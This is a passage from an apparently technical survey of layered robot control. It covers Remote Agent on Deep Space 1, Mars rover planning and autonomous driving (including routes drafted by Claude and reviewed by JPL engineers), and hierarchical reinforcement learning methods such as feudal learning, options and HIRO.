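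An example with invented numbers shows how much detection matters. Suppose each attempt to get through a door fails 20% of the time, independently of the others, and the robot may try three times. If it detects every failure, all three attempts fail only 0.8% of the time. If it misses one failure in ten, it fails to get through 3.0% of the time, and in most of these cases (2.4% overall) it carries on as if it had succeeded. More attempts would not reduce that 2.4%, because the robot doesn't retry after a failure it has missed.

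Alfred's wall-following behaviour shows how a designer can build in detection. It measured the distance to the wall with a sideways sonar and ignored any reading much longer than the last good one, because a sudden jump probably meant a reflection or an open door. It then turned back to the heading it had at the last good reading. It stopped if it travelled more than two metres without another good reading, which limited how far it could go on old information.

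A planner that receives a signal when something fails does not need to check on the robot at fixed intervals, provided the robot can wait safely while the planner works. The operator of the storage tank, by contrast, had to visit often enough to catch a rising level. But the signals cover only the failures that someone thought to monitor. If Alfred's estimate of its position were wrong, it could enter the wrong room and record a success, much as a plant can hold a wrong setpoint with no tracking error.

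After a robot detects a failure, its layers can respond in steps. Bonasso and colleagues tested this on a simulated repair robot at a space station. When an attachment point failed, the RAP chose another from a list, and the planner adjusted the rest of the schedule to allow for the delay. When an arm failed, the RAP switched to another arm. More serious failures made the planner abandon all work at a site, and after enough of them the planner sent the robot back to its dock.

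### Who starts the planner

In 3T, the planner gives the sequencer a plan and monitors its progress. In ATLANTIS, the sequencer starts and stops the planner's calculations and uses the results as advice. Gat argues that this arrangement prevents a slow planner from delaying the robot's reaction to unexpected events. Gat also reports that a robot could still navigate with the planner removed.

A test on Robbie, a prototype Mars rover at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), shows how a sequencer can use a planner's advice. Robbie had to visit three places, A, B and C, with no map. It moved at about two metres a minute and recalculated its direction three times a minute, or about every 70 centimetres. Its initial plan was to visit B, then A, then C. On the way to A, its cameras detected obstacles that made C easier to reach than A, and the planner's advice was to go there first. The sequencer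 postponed the visit to A and sent the rover to C.

Gat then ran simulations with many more obstacles and poorer vision, for over 20 hours and 30 kilometres in total. In one run, the planner calculated that the robot did not have enough fuel to collect its last rock sample and get home, so it advised refuelling first. On the way back, the robot had to go around an obstacle that its cameras had missed. The planner received no information about the detour and didn't need any. Leaving the planner uninformed would not always be safe, since a long enough detour could use up the fuel that the plan required.

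The two arrangements can be combined. RAPs can query the planner while the robot is moving, and an ATLANTIS sequencer can request a complete plan and carry it out. Putting the planner in charge suits errands with deadlines and shared resources, because the planner can consider several tasks together. When the sequencer is in charge, its programmer has to anticipate when it will need to call the planner.

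James Albus's Real-time Control System (RCS) divides the work by time scale rather than by what each layer stores, and it can have as many levels as the machine needs. Kaminka's lecture slides *Robot Control* describe a strict hierarchy in which commands pass down and response times grow exponentially with each level up. If the bottom level responds in 10 milliseconds and each level takes ten times as long as the one below, the fifth responds in 100 seconds. Every level has its own sensing, world model and planning, so even a low level can plan a little way ahead.

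RCS therefore gives designers more guidance than ATLANTIS but requires them to build more parts. A related design by Albus and colleagues, NASREM, already had nearly all the connections found in 3T. However, Bonasso and colleagues note that most robots built on NASREM were remotely operated and followed the old sense-plan-act pattern.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let a program with a similar structure, Remote Agent, operate Deep Space 1, a spacecraft for testing new technologies. Operators sent goals to Remote Agent instead of the usual detailed list of timed commands. The goals included an hour of navigation work each day and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine.

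*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the three main parts of Remote Agent. A planner took 50 to 90 minutes to turn the goals into a schedule. An executive, which corresponds to Gat's sequencer, broke each task into commands for the ordinary flight software. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to work out what had failed. Remote Agent controlled the ion engine, the camera, navigation, the direction the spacecraft pointed and some power switches. Operators could shut it off with a single command.

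If the camera did not respond, the executive first tried a repair that Livingstone suggested. JPL's press release *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* gives the example of switching the camera off and on again. If no repair worked, the executive discarded the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state and requested a new plan. For the most serious problems, the software waited for help from Earth. Such a slow planner was acceptable because the spacecraft could wait safely in standby for an hour or more.

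The planner could also run out of time. A fault might require a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in a two-day test. The team tested the planner at 88 starting times, chosen around the moments when the plan's structure would change. From the results, they estimated that it would fail at about 0.5% of all starting times, and they prepared a procedure for that case.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the flight test, which began on Monday 17 May. Remote Agent correctly made a new plan when the team simulated a camera switch stuck on. At about 7:00 on Tuesday morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine as expected. The program seemed otherwise healthy and the spacecraft was in no danger. The team sent low-level commands through the executive to find out more, and then stopped the experiment.

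By late afternoon they had found the fault. Two parts of the executive that ran at the same time were each waiting for a signal from the other. This happened only if the two parts reached a certain point in the wrong order, which had not occurred in thousands of runs on the ground. The executive was supposed to respond to failed tasks, but here the executive itself had stopped. People noticed the problem because they expected the engine to turn off and it didn't.

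The team wrote a correction and, in about ten hours overnight, prepared a new six-hour test. The mission's managers approved the test but not the correction, because there had been too little time to check it. They judged that the fault was very unlikely to recur within six hours.

During the second test, on Friday, a message about the state of the ion engine never reached Remote Agent, so its record of the engine was wrong. The error caused no harm, and Remote Agent completed the remaining tasks. Bernard and colleagues say that sending such readings repeatedly would have avoided the problem. When a system reports only changes, a lost message can't be distinguished from no change.

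The team counts the experiment as a complete success because Remote Agent met all its objectives. Most of these objectives were to demonstrate abilities, such as replanning after a failure, so meeting them does not show how reliable the software would be on a long mission. The hardware faults were all simulated, and two real software problems appeared in less than two days of operation. The flight does show that a slow planner and a fast executive could work together on a real spacecraft to pursue goals sent from the ground, and that people could step in when the executive stopped.

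### Blurred boundaries and conflicting models

One objection to the design is that the boundaries between its layers are only conventions. Under the design's rules, Alfred's response to a collision belonged in the sequencer, but it was put in the controller. By the time Alfred detected a collision, its motors were already straining, and the controller could back it away sooner. Gat accepts such exceptions and says the rules come from experience with robots, not from theory. Steck suggests practical tests instead, which place a job in the bottom layer if it always finishes within a fixed, very short time, and in the top layer if it requires predicting future results.

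Planning no longer happens only in the top layer. Gat wrote that nobody could build a planner fast enough to run inside the controller in realistic surroundings, but model predictive control now plans some robot movements inside the controller. Choosing a route through a building or scheduling a day's work is a different kind of problem, so there is still a case for a separate planner.

A more serious objection is that the layers can use conflicting models of the same machine. Remote Agent's planner, executive and diagnosis program each had its own model of the spacecraft, written by a different team. To find out how the software handled the camera, someone had to ask three people. Bernard and colleagues found that different parts of a model sometimes relied on conflicting assumptions that nobody had written down. Tests of the planner, for instance, were based on the assumption that the spacecraft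 would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but a turn could take over an hour.

The usual reply is that the planner's model should leave out details that the lower layers can handle. This worked to some extent on Remote Agent. When the team learned late in the project how the flight software really behaved, they changed the executive's procedures and could usually leave the planner's model alone. But a simplified model must still be accurate about whatever the plan depends on, including how long a turn takes. Bernard and colleagues recommend having one team write all the models for each part of the spacecraft, which would make such conflicts easier to find.

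### What current robot software keeps

According to Steck, designers of complex mobile robots had largely settled by 2009 on combining a planner with fast reactive behaviours. Steck's own design, for a robot that would navigate a university campus, has a middle layer that reports a blocked path and requests a new route from the planner. Nav2, the navigation software for the widely used Robot Operating System 2, keeps the same division. It has separate programs for planning a path and following it, and a "behaviour tree", a branching set of conditions and actions, determines when to run each. If the robot gets stuck, the tree can make it wait, turn on the spot or back up before reporting failure.

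Newer systems still have layers but divide the work between them differently. The Mars rover Perseverance carries a planner that reschedules its activities on board, and some robots that learn from images and language pair a slow neural network with a fast one. The middle layer varies most. Some designs keep the sequencer as a separate program that people can read and change, while others leave its work to a planner or a trained network.

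## Mars rovers: one set of commands a day

NASA operates two rovers on Mars, Curiosity and Perseverance. The slow upper layer for both is a team of people on Earth. On a typical working day, the team sends a rover a complete plan for the next sol, or for several sols before a weekend. The rover carries out the plan without further help, and the team learns the results afterwards. People therefore review the rover about once a day, although a wheel can get stuck within minutes.

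### Why commands go out about once a sol

Distance only partly explains why Mars rovers get one set of commands a day. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to get there. If a rover driving at 90 metres an hour photographed a dangerous rock, a command to stop would arrive 25 minutes later at the earliest, after the rover had driven another 37 metres. The delay rules out steering by remote control, but it would still leave time for more than 50 exchanges a sol.

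The radio link and the power supply reduce that number. The rovers send their data through orbiters, which are within reach only at certain times of the sol. A rover that is awake also uses more power than its generator supplies (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*), so it takes naps during the sol to recharge its battery.

The last constraint is the working day on Earth. *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical sol for Curiosity. The rover receives new commands in the Martian morning, carries them out, and sends data to Earth during several relay passes. Engineers call a pass "decisional" if its data arrive by the start of the next planning shift, in time for the team to use them in the next plan. Anything the rover records after the last decisional pass has to wait for a later plan.

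### One planning cycle

A planning cycle for Perseverance starts when the decisional data reach Earth. Engineers check the rover's health, see how much of the last plan it completed and work out where it is. Scientists choose what to photograph, measure or drill, and engineers called rover planners draw the route of the next drive. The planning tool described in *COCPIT Mars Perseverance Rover* models when each piece of data will reach Earth, so the team knows which data it will have for later plans.

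The team then checks the plan against about 800 flight rules, which are operating restrictions it must follow unless the team grants a waiver (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*). When Perseverance landed in 2021, software checked only about 60 of these rules, and people did much of the remaining checking by hand. The team also runs the plan through a simulator based on the rover's own flight software. After approval, NASA's Deep Space Network of radio antennas transmits the whole plan as one bundle.

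At the start of their missions, the teams for Curiosity and earlier rovers spent two eight-hour shifts on each plan. By March 2025, the Perseverance team needed less than six hours on average to plan a single sol.

The daily plan also has slower layers of human planning above it. *Evolution of the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover's Strategic Planning Process* (Sun, Sholes and colleagues, 2024) describes project leaders who decide which regions to explore over several years, and campaign planners who set a route and a number of samples for the next 200 to 280 sols. Another group plans the coming week.

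If a plan never arrives, the rover loses time but can wait safely while parked, like the Deep Space 1 spacecraft in standby. In July 2023 a transmitter on Earth failed, and Curiosity did not receive its weekend plan. Free (2023) reports in *Planning Take Two* that nothing was wrong with the rover, which had nothing to do until the next plan.

### Sols planned without the latest data

Because a sol is 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, the rover's working hours drift through a full Earth day about every 36 days. For part of that time, the decisional data arrive in the evening on Earth. The team begins planning the next morning, when the rover is already starting a sol without new commands. When the plan is ready, the team has to wait for the next Martian morning to send it.

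The team works around this by planning two sols at once and keeping the rover parked for one of them. If the rover drove on that sol, the team would have to plan the next one without knowing exactly where the rover was or what was in front of it. Gaines and colleagues call these restricted sols. Such sols made up 41% of Curiosity's mission up to the time of the study. In the three campaigns the study examined, restricted sols and difficult terrain slowed the team down the most.

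Perseverance has the same problem. Sun and colleagues found that the team lacked enough data from the previous sol on 18% of sols in the first campaign, 39% in the second and 42% in the third. The first campaign lasted 280 sols. The team lacked enough data on 50 of them, and Mars was behind the Sun and out of contact for another 19. The team lost 61 more to faults, such as drives that stopped early and plans that never reached Mars. The campaign advanced on the remaining 150 sols, or 54%.

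A rover can still do useful work on a sol planned without new data. One Monday in spring 2026, data from Curiosity did not arrive in time for planning, and the team did not know exactly where the rover was. According to Schwenzer (2026), in *Mars Curiosity Blog, Sols 4852-4858*, the team scheduled activities that did not require knowing the rover's position. They planned two observations with AEGIS, software that finds a rock by itself and aims a laser instrument at it, and added films of dust devils and other studies of the atmosphere.

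### How AutoNav chooses a path

Driving is the most useful thing a rover can do without people. For a long drive by Perseverance, rover planners use images from orbit to draw waypoints. They add "keep-in" zones, which the rover may not leave, and "keep-out" zones, which it may not enter. The AutoNav software steers the rover between the waypoints. It maps the ground from pairs of camera images, looks for hazards and picks a clear path. It checks up to 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*.

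Verma, Maimone and colleagues explain in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* how the software checks a path. For each short stretch, usually one metre, it calculates a box containing every position a wheel could reach, allowing for slip. It then checks how far a wheel could drop anywhere in that box and whether a rock could touch the rover's belly. The software allows for more slip on steeper slopes, which makes the boxes larger, so fewer paths pass.

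People set the limits for these checks, and the rover stops when it reaches one of them. A drive can end in several ways:

- The time allowed for driving runs out, which is how every AutoNav drive is meant to end.
- AutoNav finds no path that satisfies its limits.
- The wheels slip too much. At 60% slip, which was the limit for the first three years, the rover moves only 4 metres for every 10 metres that its wheels turn.
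- The rover tilts by more than 25 degrees. The software checks this eight times a second, or about 115,000 times in a four-hour drive.
- A motor stalls or draws too much current.

The tilt limits show how a margin can shorten a rover's drives. Perseverance could tilt by 25 degrees before it had to stop, but AutoNav originally rejected any path steeper than 16 degrees. This 9-degree margin made little difference on the flat crater floor. In March 2024 the rover reached steeper and rockier ground, and AutoNav could no longer find a way through. For two months people planned each drive only as far as they could see, and the average drive was 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for AutoNav drives. The team ran thousands of simulated drives and raised the planning limit, first to 20 degrees and then to 24, while keeping the stop limit at 25.

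How much of the driving is autonomous depends on the definition. Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* (2026) that Perseverance had driven over 42.3 kilometres by 11 December 2025, more than 90% of it autonomously. That figure includes stretches where the rover mapped the ground but followed a path drawn by people regardless of what the map showed. AutoNav could choose its own path for 75.28% of the distance, or about 32 kilometres. It drove at about 93 metres an hour, slightly faster than the 82 metres an hour on a fixed path. A separate computer processes the images while the rover moves, so the rover doesn't have to stop to plan.

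On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres in a single sol, the longest drive by any Mars rover, and AutoNav chose the path for 403 of them. People helped set the record by scheduling the drive to start as soon as the motors were warm and working out how late it could continue before the low Sun shone into the cameras.

### Losing track of position

Mars has no satellite navigation, so the rover estimates its position from its own movement. In a method called visual odometry, the software tracks rocks and other features from one image to the next and calculates how far the rover has moved. Each estimate contains a small error, and the errors add up.

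Keep-out zones are positions on a map, so they protect the rover only if it knows where it is on that map. The software therefore keeps an estimate of its own uncertainty and enlarges every keep-out zone by that amount, much as a planner tightens its limits by the tracking error. It shrinks the keep-in zones in the same way. Suppose two keep-out zones are W metres apart, the rover needs a gap of b metres, and the uncertainty starts at u_0 and grows by k for each metre driven. After d metres, the rover can still pass if

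W − 2·(u_0 + k·d) ≥ b

With invented values of W = 20 metres, b = 4 metres, u_0 = 1 metre and k = 0.02, the gap closes after 350 metres. The software then ends the drive, even though the ground may be safe, because it can no longer confirm that.

Until 2026, only people could reset the uncertainty in the rover's position. They compared its images with the map made from orbit and sent the new position with the next plan. In *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars* (2026), Vandi Verma of JPL compares this to being alone in a desert with one phone call a day to ask where you are. The rover's longest autonomous drive was 699.9 metres over three days, and position uncertainty kept it from going further, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy*.

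On 2 February 2026 the rover found its position by itself for the first time. After an autonomous drive of 159 metres, it took five pairs of images, turned them into a view from above and matched it to a map the team had sent in December. A match reduces the uncertainty in the rover's position to the scale of the orbital map, usually 1 to 2 metres. With the invented numbers above, the rover could then drive about 350 metres more before the gap closed again.

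The calculation runs on a commercial processor that JPL installed to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. The processor is more than 20 times as fast as the rover's main computers, but its memory has no protection against radiation, and engineers found at least 46 faulty bits. The software now avoids the faulty memory and repeats the calculation. It accepts a position only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On 2 February the first attempt failed because of a memory error, and the next two gave identical answers. A second test two weeks later also succeeded.

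These tests show that the method works on Mars, but they do not yet show how much further it will let the rover drive. Verma and colleagues expect drives of more than a kilometre. People will still have to supply the map and mark the zones, and the rover will still have to stop when it runs out of time or energy.

### Simple Planner: changing the schedule on Mars

AutoNav decides where the rover drives, but until 2023 people set the start time of every activity. They had to guess how long each activity would take and how cold the motors would be, and they left a margin after each one in case they guessed wrong. The rover usually finished early and then sat idle, awake and using power, until the next start time.

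Simple Planner replaces the fixed times. For each activity, people now send an estimate of its duration and energy use, the period in which it may start, and any other activities that must come first. They also set a minimum battery charge. A program on the rover, the Onboard Planner, works out the schedule, including when to heat the motors and when the rover should sleep.

*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes a planner with two parts that run at different speeds, like the deliberator and sequencer in a three-layer robot. The slower part builds the schedule, which takes about 6 seconds on average. It finds a suitable time for one activity, then moves on to the next, and never goes back to improve an earlier choice, because the rover's main processor runs at only 133 MHz and is shared by about 90 tasks. The faster part, the plan controller, runs about once a second. If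 the rover is idle, the controller checks whether the next activity can start early. If an activity isn't ready, the controller delays it, and cancels it if the delay becomes too long.

Suppose the plan allows 90 minutes to warm the motors before a drive, but they are warm after 60. The controller starts the drive 30 minutes early. If the drive also ends early, the controller moves the photographs to an earlier time. A large change like this also makes the slower part build a new schedule from the battery's actual charge. If there is energy to spare, it can add activities the team marked as optional, and otherwise the rover can go to sleep sooner. If the charge is lower than forecast, the planner has to delay or leave out activities to keep the battery above its minimum charge.

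Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, report that the rover builds about 16 schedules a sol. Perseverance therefore has layers that range from months to a fraction of a second:

| Layer | How often it acts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign plan (people) | Every 200 to 280 sols | Sun and colleagues |
| Daily plan (people) | About once a sol | Sun and colleagues |
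| New schedule (Onboard Planner) | About 16 times a sol | Reich and Chien |
| Start times (plan controller) | Once a second | Gaines |
| Tilt check during a drive | 8 times a second | Verma and colleagues |
| Motor control | 64 times a second | Gaines |

The Onboard Planner can't change the times reserved for communication. It also can't move the arm or wheels directly; it can only start command sequences that people have written and checked. The monitors for power, temperature and battery charge that protect the rover from human mistakes also run beneath the planner.

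Even so, people no longer know exactly what the rover will do and when, which makes a plan harder to approve. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, the original idea was to simulate every way a sol could turn out, but the team now simulates only the most likely one and relies on the onboard protections for the rest. This is reasonable because the plans leave little room for surprises. Most cameras work only in daylight, for example, and some activities can't run at the same time. The team also doesn't send plans with alternative branches, so the rover won't drill a rock when the team expected it to drive.

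Development of the planner began in 2016. Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024) report in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* that the project paused in April 2020. Formal testing started in October 2021. By then the rover had been on Mars for months, so the engineers could turn plans it had carried out into test cases. They ran most tests on simulators at up to eight times real speed, and others on a full-size copy of the rover. Between May and July 2023 they tried the planner's basic functions three times on Perseverance itself. More than 150 staff had taken a training course by the time the planner took over on 5 October 2023.

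In the first year, Simple Planner added nearly 800 metres of driving, roughly a tenth of the distance the rover covered, and up to 75 metres to a single drive. When two attempts to drill a sample stopped early, on sols 942 and 947, the planner cancelled the remaining steps and let the rover sleep. This saved about 1,000 watt-hours each time, nearly 40% of the battery's charge. The third attempt succeeded, and the same weekend plan had room for a drive of more than 300 metres. Verma and colleagues estimate that without the planner, the team would have needed three more planning cycles to get that far.

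The team itself estimated these gains by comparing the planner's results with what a fixed schedule would have achieved, since no second rover ran the old system. By 25 September 2025, the planner had run 384 plans over 656 sols, and the team had gone back to fixed schedules only for special cases such as software updates and the weeks when Mars is behind the Sun. Gaines lists five flaws in the planner's software in its first year, two of which contributed to the loss of an activity.

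Planning in the slow layer remained cautious. The planner saved about 10% of the energy the rover's generator produced in its first year, but roughly half of this was wasted, partly because the team's overly pessimistic power model kept them from scheduling more work. The lowest battery charge of the year was still more than 12 percentage points above the permitted minimum, enough for almost two more hours of driving.

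### When the daily cycle was too slow

In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into soft sand and never got out. A daily review can't prevent this kind of accident, so later rovers rely on slip limits to stop them in time. But an automatic stop can cause damage, as the Perseverance team discovered in early 2024.

When a wheel jammed against a rock while steering, the software detected the stall and stopped the motor. But engineers had wired the brakes in pairs to save space, so the brake on the jammed motor couldn't close until the other motor in its pair had stopped too. Meanwhile the jammed motor sprang backwards, and its brake closed while the motor was still turning. Each of these "hard-brake" events can damage the brake and the motor, so the team allows only five per motor over the whole mission. By sol 1052, one steering motor had had three such events, with 72% of the rover's planned driving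 still to come.

Each event was over long before its data reached Earth, so people could not intervene in it. They could only count the events and stop driving before the motor had used up all five. The team halted all driving for two weeks, found the cause, and changed nine settings so that the software would stop a jammed motor more gently. Driving resumed on sol 1066. Daily supervision worked here because each event used up only part of the margin. The new settings later caused the steering motors to stop on easy ground because of high current readings, and the team had to adjust the settings again.

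In another case, the onboard limits stopped the rover when it was probably in no danger. In late 2024, Perseverance crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that visual odometry found nothing to track. Without it, the rover could not detect whether it was moving forward or spinning its wheels, and two drives in a row ended early. This stretch accounts for 42% of all visual odometry failures up to December 2025.

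For the third drive, people replaced the usual stop with a requirement for only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose 20 metres because, according to its design specifications, the rover can still free itself after turning its wheels for that distance without moving forward. This is the review-interval bound, measured in metres instead of hours. The ground was also firm enough that the rover was unlikely to get stuck. The failures continued for the first 26 metres, until the rover reached ground with more features, and the drive then went on normally.

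### Two drives planned by an AI model

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following routes that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had planned. JPL calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world. AutoNav had been choosing paths for years, but only between waypoints that people had set.

Claude did the rover planners' part of the job. Engineers at JPL first gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover. It then studied orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a path in ten-metre segments. It reviewed and revised the waypoints and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, the format the rover teams use, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*.

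JPL then ran the commands through its usual simulation, which modelled over 500,000 variables to check the rover's predicted positions and look for hazards. Engineers also reviewed the route and made small changes. They divided it more finely in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides, because pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly. JPL's announcement says the route was made "without the input of human route planners", which fits the first draft better than the final version.

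The change therefore affected only the slow layer. Claude worked on Earth before the team sent the plan, while people could still correct it, and did not control the rover during the drive. On Mars, AutoNav still looked for obstacles between the waypoints, and the limits on tilt and slip still applied. The checks also used different information, so one could reveal a problem that another did not. For example, the simulation might not reveal a ripple that was unclear from orbit, but the engineers could see it in the rover's pictures.

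Two successful drives are too few to show how often Claude would plan a dangerous route, and neither JPL nor Anthropic compares Claude's waypoints with ones that people drew independently for the same ground. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route. Faster planning could help on sols when the data arrive only a few hours before the commands are due, but not when the data arrive too late for any plan or when the team has gone home for the night.

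## Learned hierarchies: managers that set goals for faster workers

People wrote the rules a Mars rover uses to choose its path and decide when to stop. In a learned hierarchy, two layers of a computer program learn their behaviour from experience instead. The upper layer, often called the manager, learns which goals to set, and the lower layer, or worker, learns how to reach them.

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent improves by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, such as a robot's position, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for γ^10, or about 35% of its size. Many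 methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the discounted sum of future rewards the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Learning is slow when rewards are rare. An agent in a large maze may wander for thousands of steps before it first finds the exit, and the value estimates then spread back from the exit one step at a time.

### Feudal learning

Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, split the learner into levels to speed up learning. They tested the idea on a maze of 32 by 32 squares, which they divided into quarters, then divided each quarter into quarters, and so on. A manager at each higher level tells the level below to move to a neighbouring region or to search for the exit inside the current one, and only the lowest level moves the agent.

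Two principles govern the levels. Under "reward hiding", a manager rewards the level below for carrying out its order, even if this didn't help to find the exit. A worker that reaches the exit while disobeying gets nothing. The lower levels can therefore learn to move around well before the agent has ever found the exit. Under "information hiding", each level receives only the detail it needs for its own choices. The top manager receives no information about individual squares, and the lowest level receives none about the orders given to its manager.

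The feudal system was slower than ordinary learning at first because it wasted many moves on impossible orders. Later it became much faster, since it could send the agent straight to a distant region instead of exploring every square on the way. The same happened after Dayan and Hinton moved the exit. They did little to tune either system, so the size of the advantage means little. In some places, the division into quarters made the agent take a longer route. They worried more that what happens next may depend on details missing from a manager's coarse view, which can make the task impossible to learn.

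Dayan and Hinton mention a 1992 system by Jameson that is closer to cascade control. Its upper layer learned to issue, on a slow timescale, a path for the lower layer to follow. The lower layer's reward depended on its squared error in tracking that path. The system learned to balance an upright pole for long periods.

### Options

In 1999 Sutton, Precup and Singh described a more general kind of lower layer, the option. An option is a policy together with a rule for when to stop, such as "follow the corridor until it turns". The manager chooses an option, the option controls the agent until it stops, and the manager then chooses again. If option ω starts in state s and runs for k steps, its value is

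Q(s, ω) = E[R_1 + γR_2 + … + γ^(k−1)·R_k + γ^k·max Q(s′, ω′)]

Here R_1 to R_k are the rewards along the way, s′ is the state in which the option stops, and the maximum is over the options ω′ available in s′. E is the average over all possible outcomes.

In a small U-shaped maze, an agent starts at (0, 0) and the exit is at (0, 4), but a wall between them forces it to go through (4, 0) and (4, 4), a route of 12 steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the exit and nothing before that. With three options that each run for four steps, one per side of the U, and γ = 0.9, the equation gives a value of 0.9³ = 0.729 at (4, 4). The value is 0.9⁴ × 0.729 = 0.478 at (4, 0) and 0.9⁴ × 0.478 = 0.314 at the start. An agent that learned step by step would arrive at the same 0.314, but the reward would have to spread back through 12 estimates instead of three.

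The saving has a price if the options are poor. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, build on a 2017 result by Fruit and Lazaric, which splits the total loss over T steps into two parts:

loss = loss while learning to choose options + T·(V* − V*_Ω)

V* is the best value any policy can achieve, and V*_Ω is the best value achievable with the given options. The first part tends to be smaller with options because the manager makes fewer decisions. The second part grows as long as the agent runs, however well the manager chooses.

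Agents can also learn the options themselves, but those trained only on the task's reward often learn useless ones. Either every option stops after one step, so the manager has to choose again at every step, or a single option runs for the whole task and leaves the manager nothing to decide.

### Rewarding the worker for closing the distance

Goal-conditioned methods avoid this by giving the worker its own reward. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a well-known version called HIRO. Every c steps the manager emits a goal g, which is the change in position it requests. For a simulated four-legged robot, this covers the positions of the body and every limb. The rewards are

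manager: R_t + R_(t+1) + … + R_(t+c−1)

worker: r_t = −‖s_t + g_t − s_(t+1)‖

The manager's reward is the task reward accumulated over the c steps. The worker's reward is minus the distance between its target state, s_t + g_t, and the state after its move, s_(t+1). After each step, the program subtracts the change in state from g so that the target state stays fixed.

In the U-shaped maze with c = 4, the manager might begin with the goal (4, 0), meaning four squares to the right. A worker that walks straight there receives rewards of −3, −2, −1 and 0. The manager receives 0 for this stretch, 0 for the next and 1 for the third. The worker therefore gets useful rewards from its first step, long before the agent finds the exit. If the manager instead sets the goal (0, 4), which is the exit but lies behind the wall, the worker can do no better than stay close to the wall and receive negative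 rewards.

### A worker that keeps changing

The manager learns from a memory of past stretches, each recording the state, the goal, the reward and where the agent ended up. Suppose that early in training the worker was given the goal (4, 0), meaning four squares to the right, and moved only two. By the time the manager learns from this record, the worker may reliably move all four. The record then no longer matches what the goal produces, and a manager trained on it may avoid a good goal.

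HIRO corrects old records by changing the goal in them. For each record it looks for a goal g̃ that would make the present worker act as the old one did, by maximizing

−½·Σ ‖a_i − μ(s_i, g̃_i)‖²

where a_i is the recorded action at step i and μ(s_i, g̃_i) is the action that the present worker would take. The program tries only ten candidates, namely the original goal, the movement that actually took place and eight random variations on that movement. In the example, the best match is probably (2, 0), and "the goal (2, 0) leads two squares right" is true of the present worker.

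Hindsight methods, such as the Hierarchical Actor-Critic that Levy, Platt and Saenko proposed in 2017, replace the original goal with the place the worker reached. In this example, that also gives (2, 0). The two approaches differ when the worker reached a place by luck. Hindsight methods treat it as a place the worker can reach on request, while HIRO checks what the current worker would do. Hindsight can also train the worker itself, since a failed attempt to move four squares is a good example of how to move two. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two styles of relabeling in a U-shaped maze. Both sped up learning compared with no relabeling, and HIRO's did better.

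Engineers usually avoid this problem by tuning the inner loop first and then leaving it unchanged. Nachum and colleagues tried this by training the worker for 2 million steps and then freezing it. This variant performed best on the easiest task but did worse on the harder ones, where the robot needs different movements at different stages and the worker has to keep learning as it reaches new places.

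HIRO's main results, from 2018, are for a simulated four-legged "ant". In Ant Gather it must collect apples (1 point each) and avoid bombs (−1 each). In Ant Maze it must walk round a U-shaped corridor, in Ant Push move a block out of its way, and in Ant Fall push a block into a chasm to make a bridge. The results are averages over ten runs of 10 million steps.

| Method | Ant Gather, points | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
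|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| Feudal networks, best of four variants on each task | 0.85 | 16% | 56% | 7% |
| SNN4HRL, which trains the worker first and then freezes it | 1.92 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| VIME, an exploration method without layers | 1.42 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The gap is large, though Nachum and colleagues had to reimplement the feudal networks and left out one component. A single policy trained with HIRO's learning algorithm made almost no progress. Without the relabeling, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks but did clearly worse on Ant Push and Ant Fall.

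### Why a hierarchy helps

These results don't show which part of the design produced them. A layered agent both explores and learns differently from a flat one (an agent with a single policy). *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) separated these effects on four ant tasks.

One experiment varied how long each goal lasted, separately for training and for collecting experience. In training, it mattered only that the manager learned from stretches longer than one step. Longer stretches helped somewhat more when the agent was collecting experience. Another experiment trained a flat "shadow" agent on data that came 30% from HIRO's experience and 70% from its own attempts. If goals in themselves made learning easier, the shadow agent should have lagged behind HIRO. When it learned from rewards summed over three steps, it matched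 HIRO on three tasks and fell slightly short on Ant Maze.

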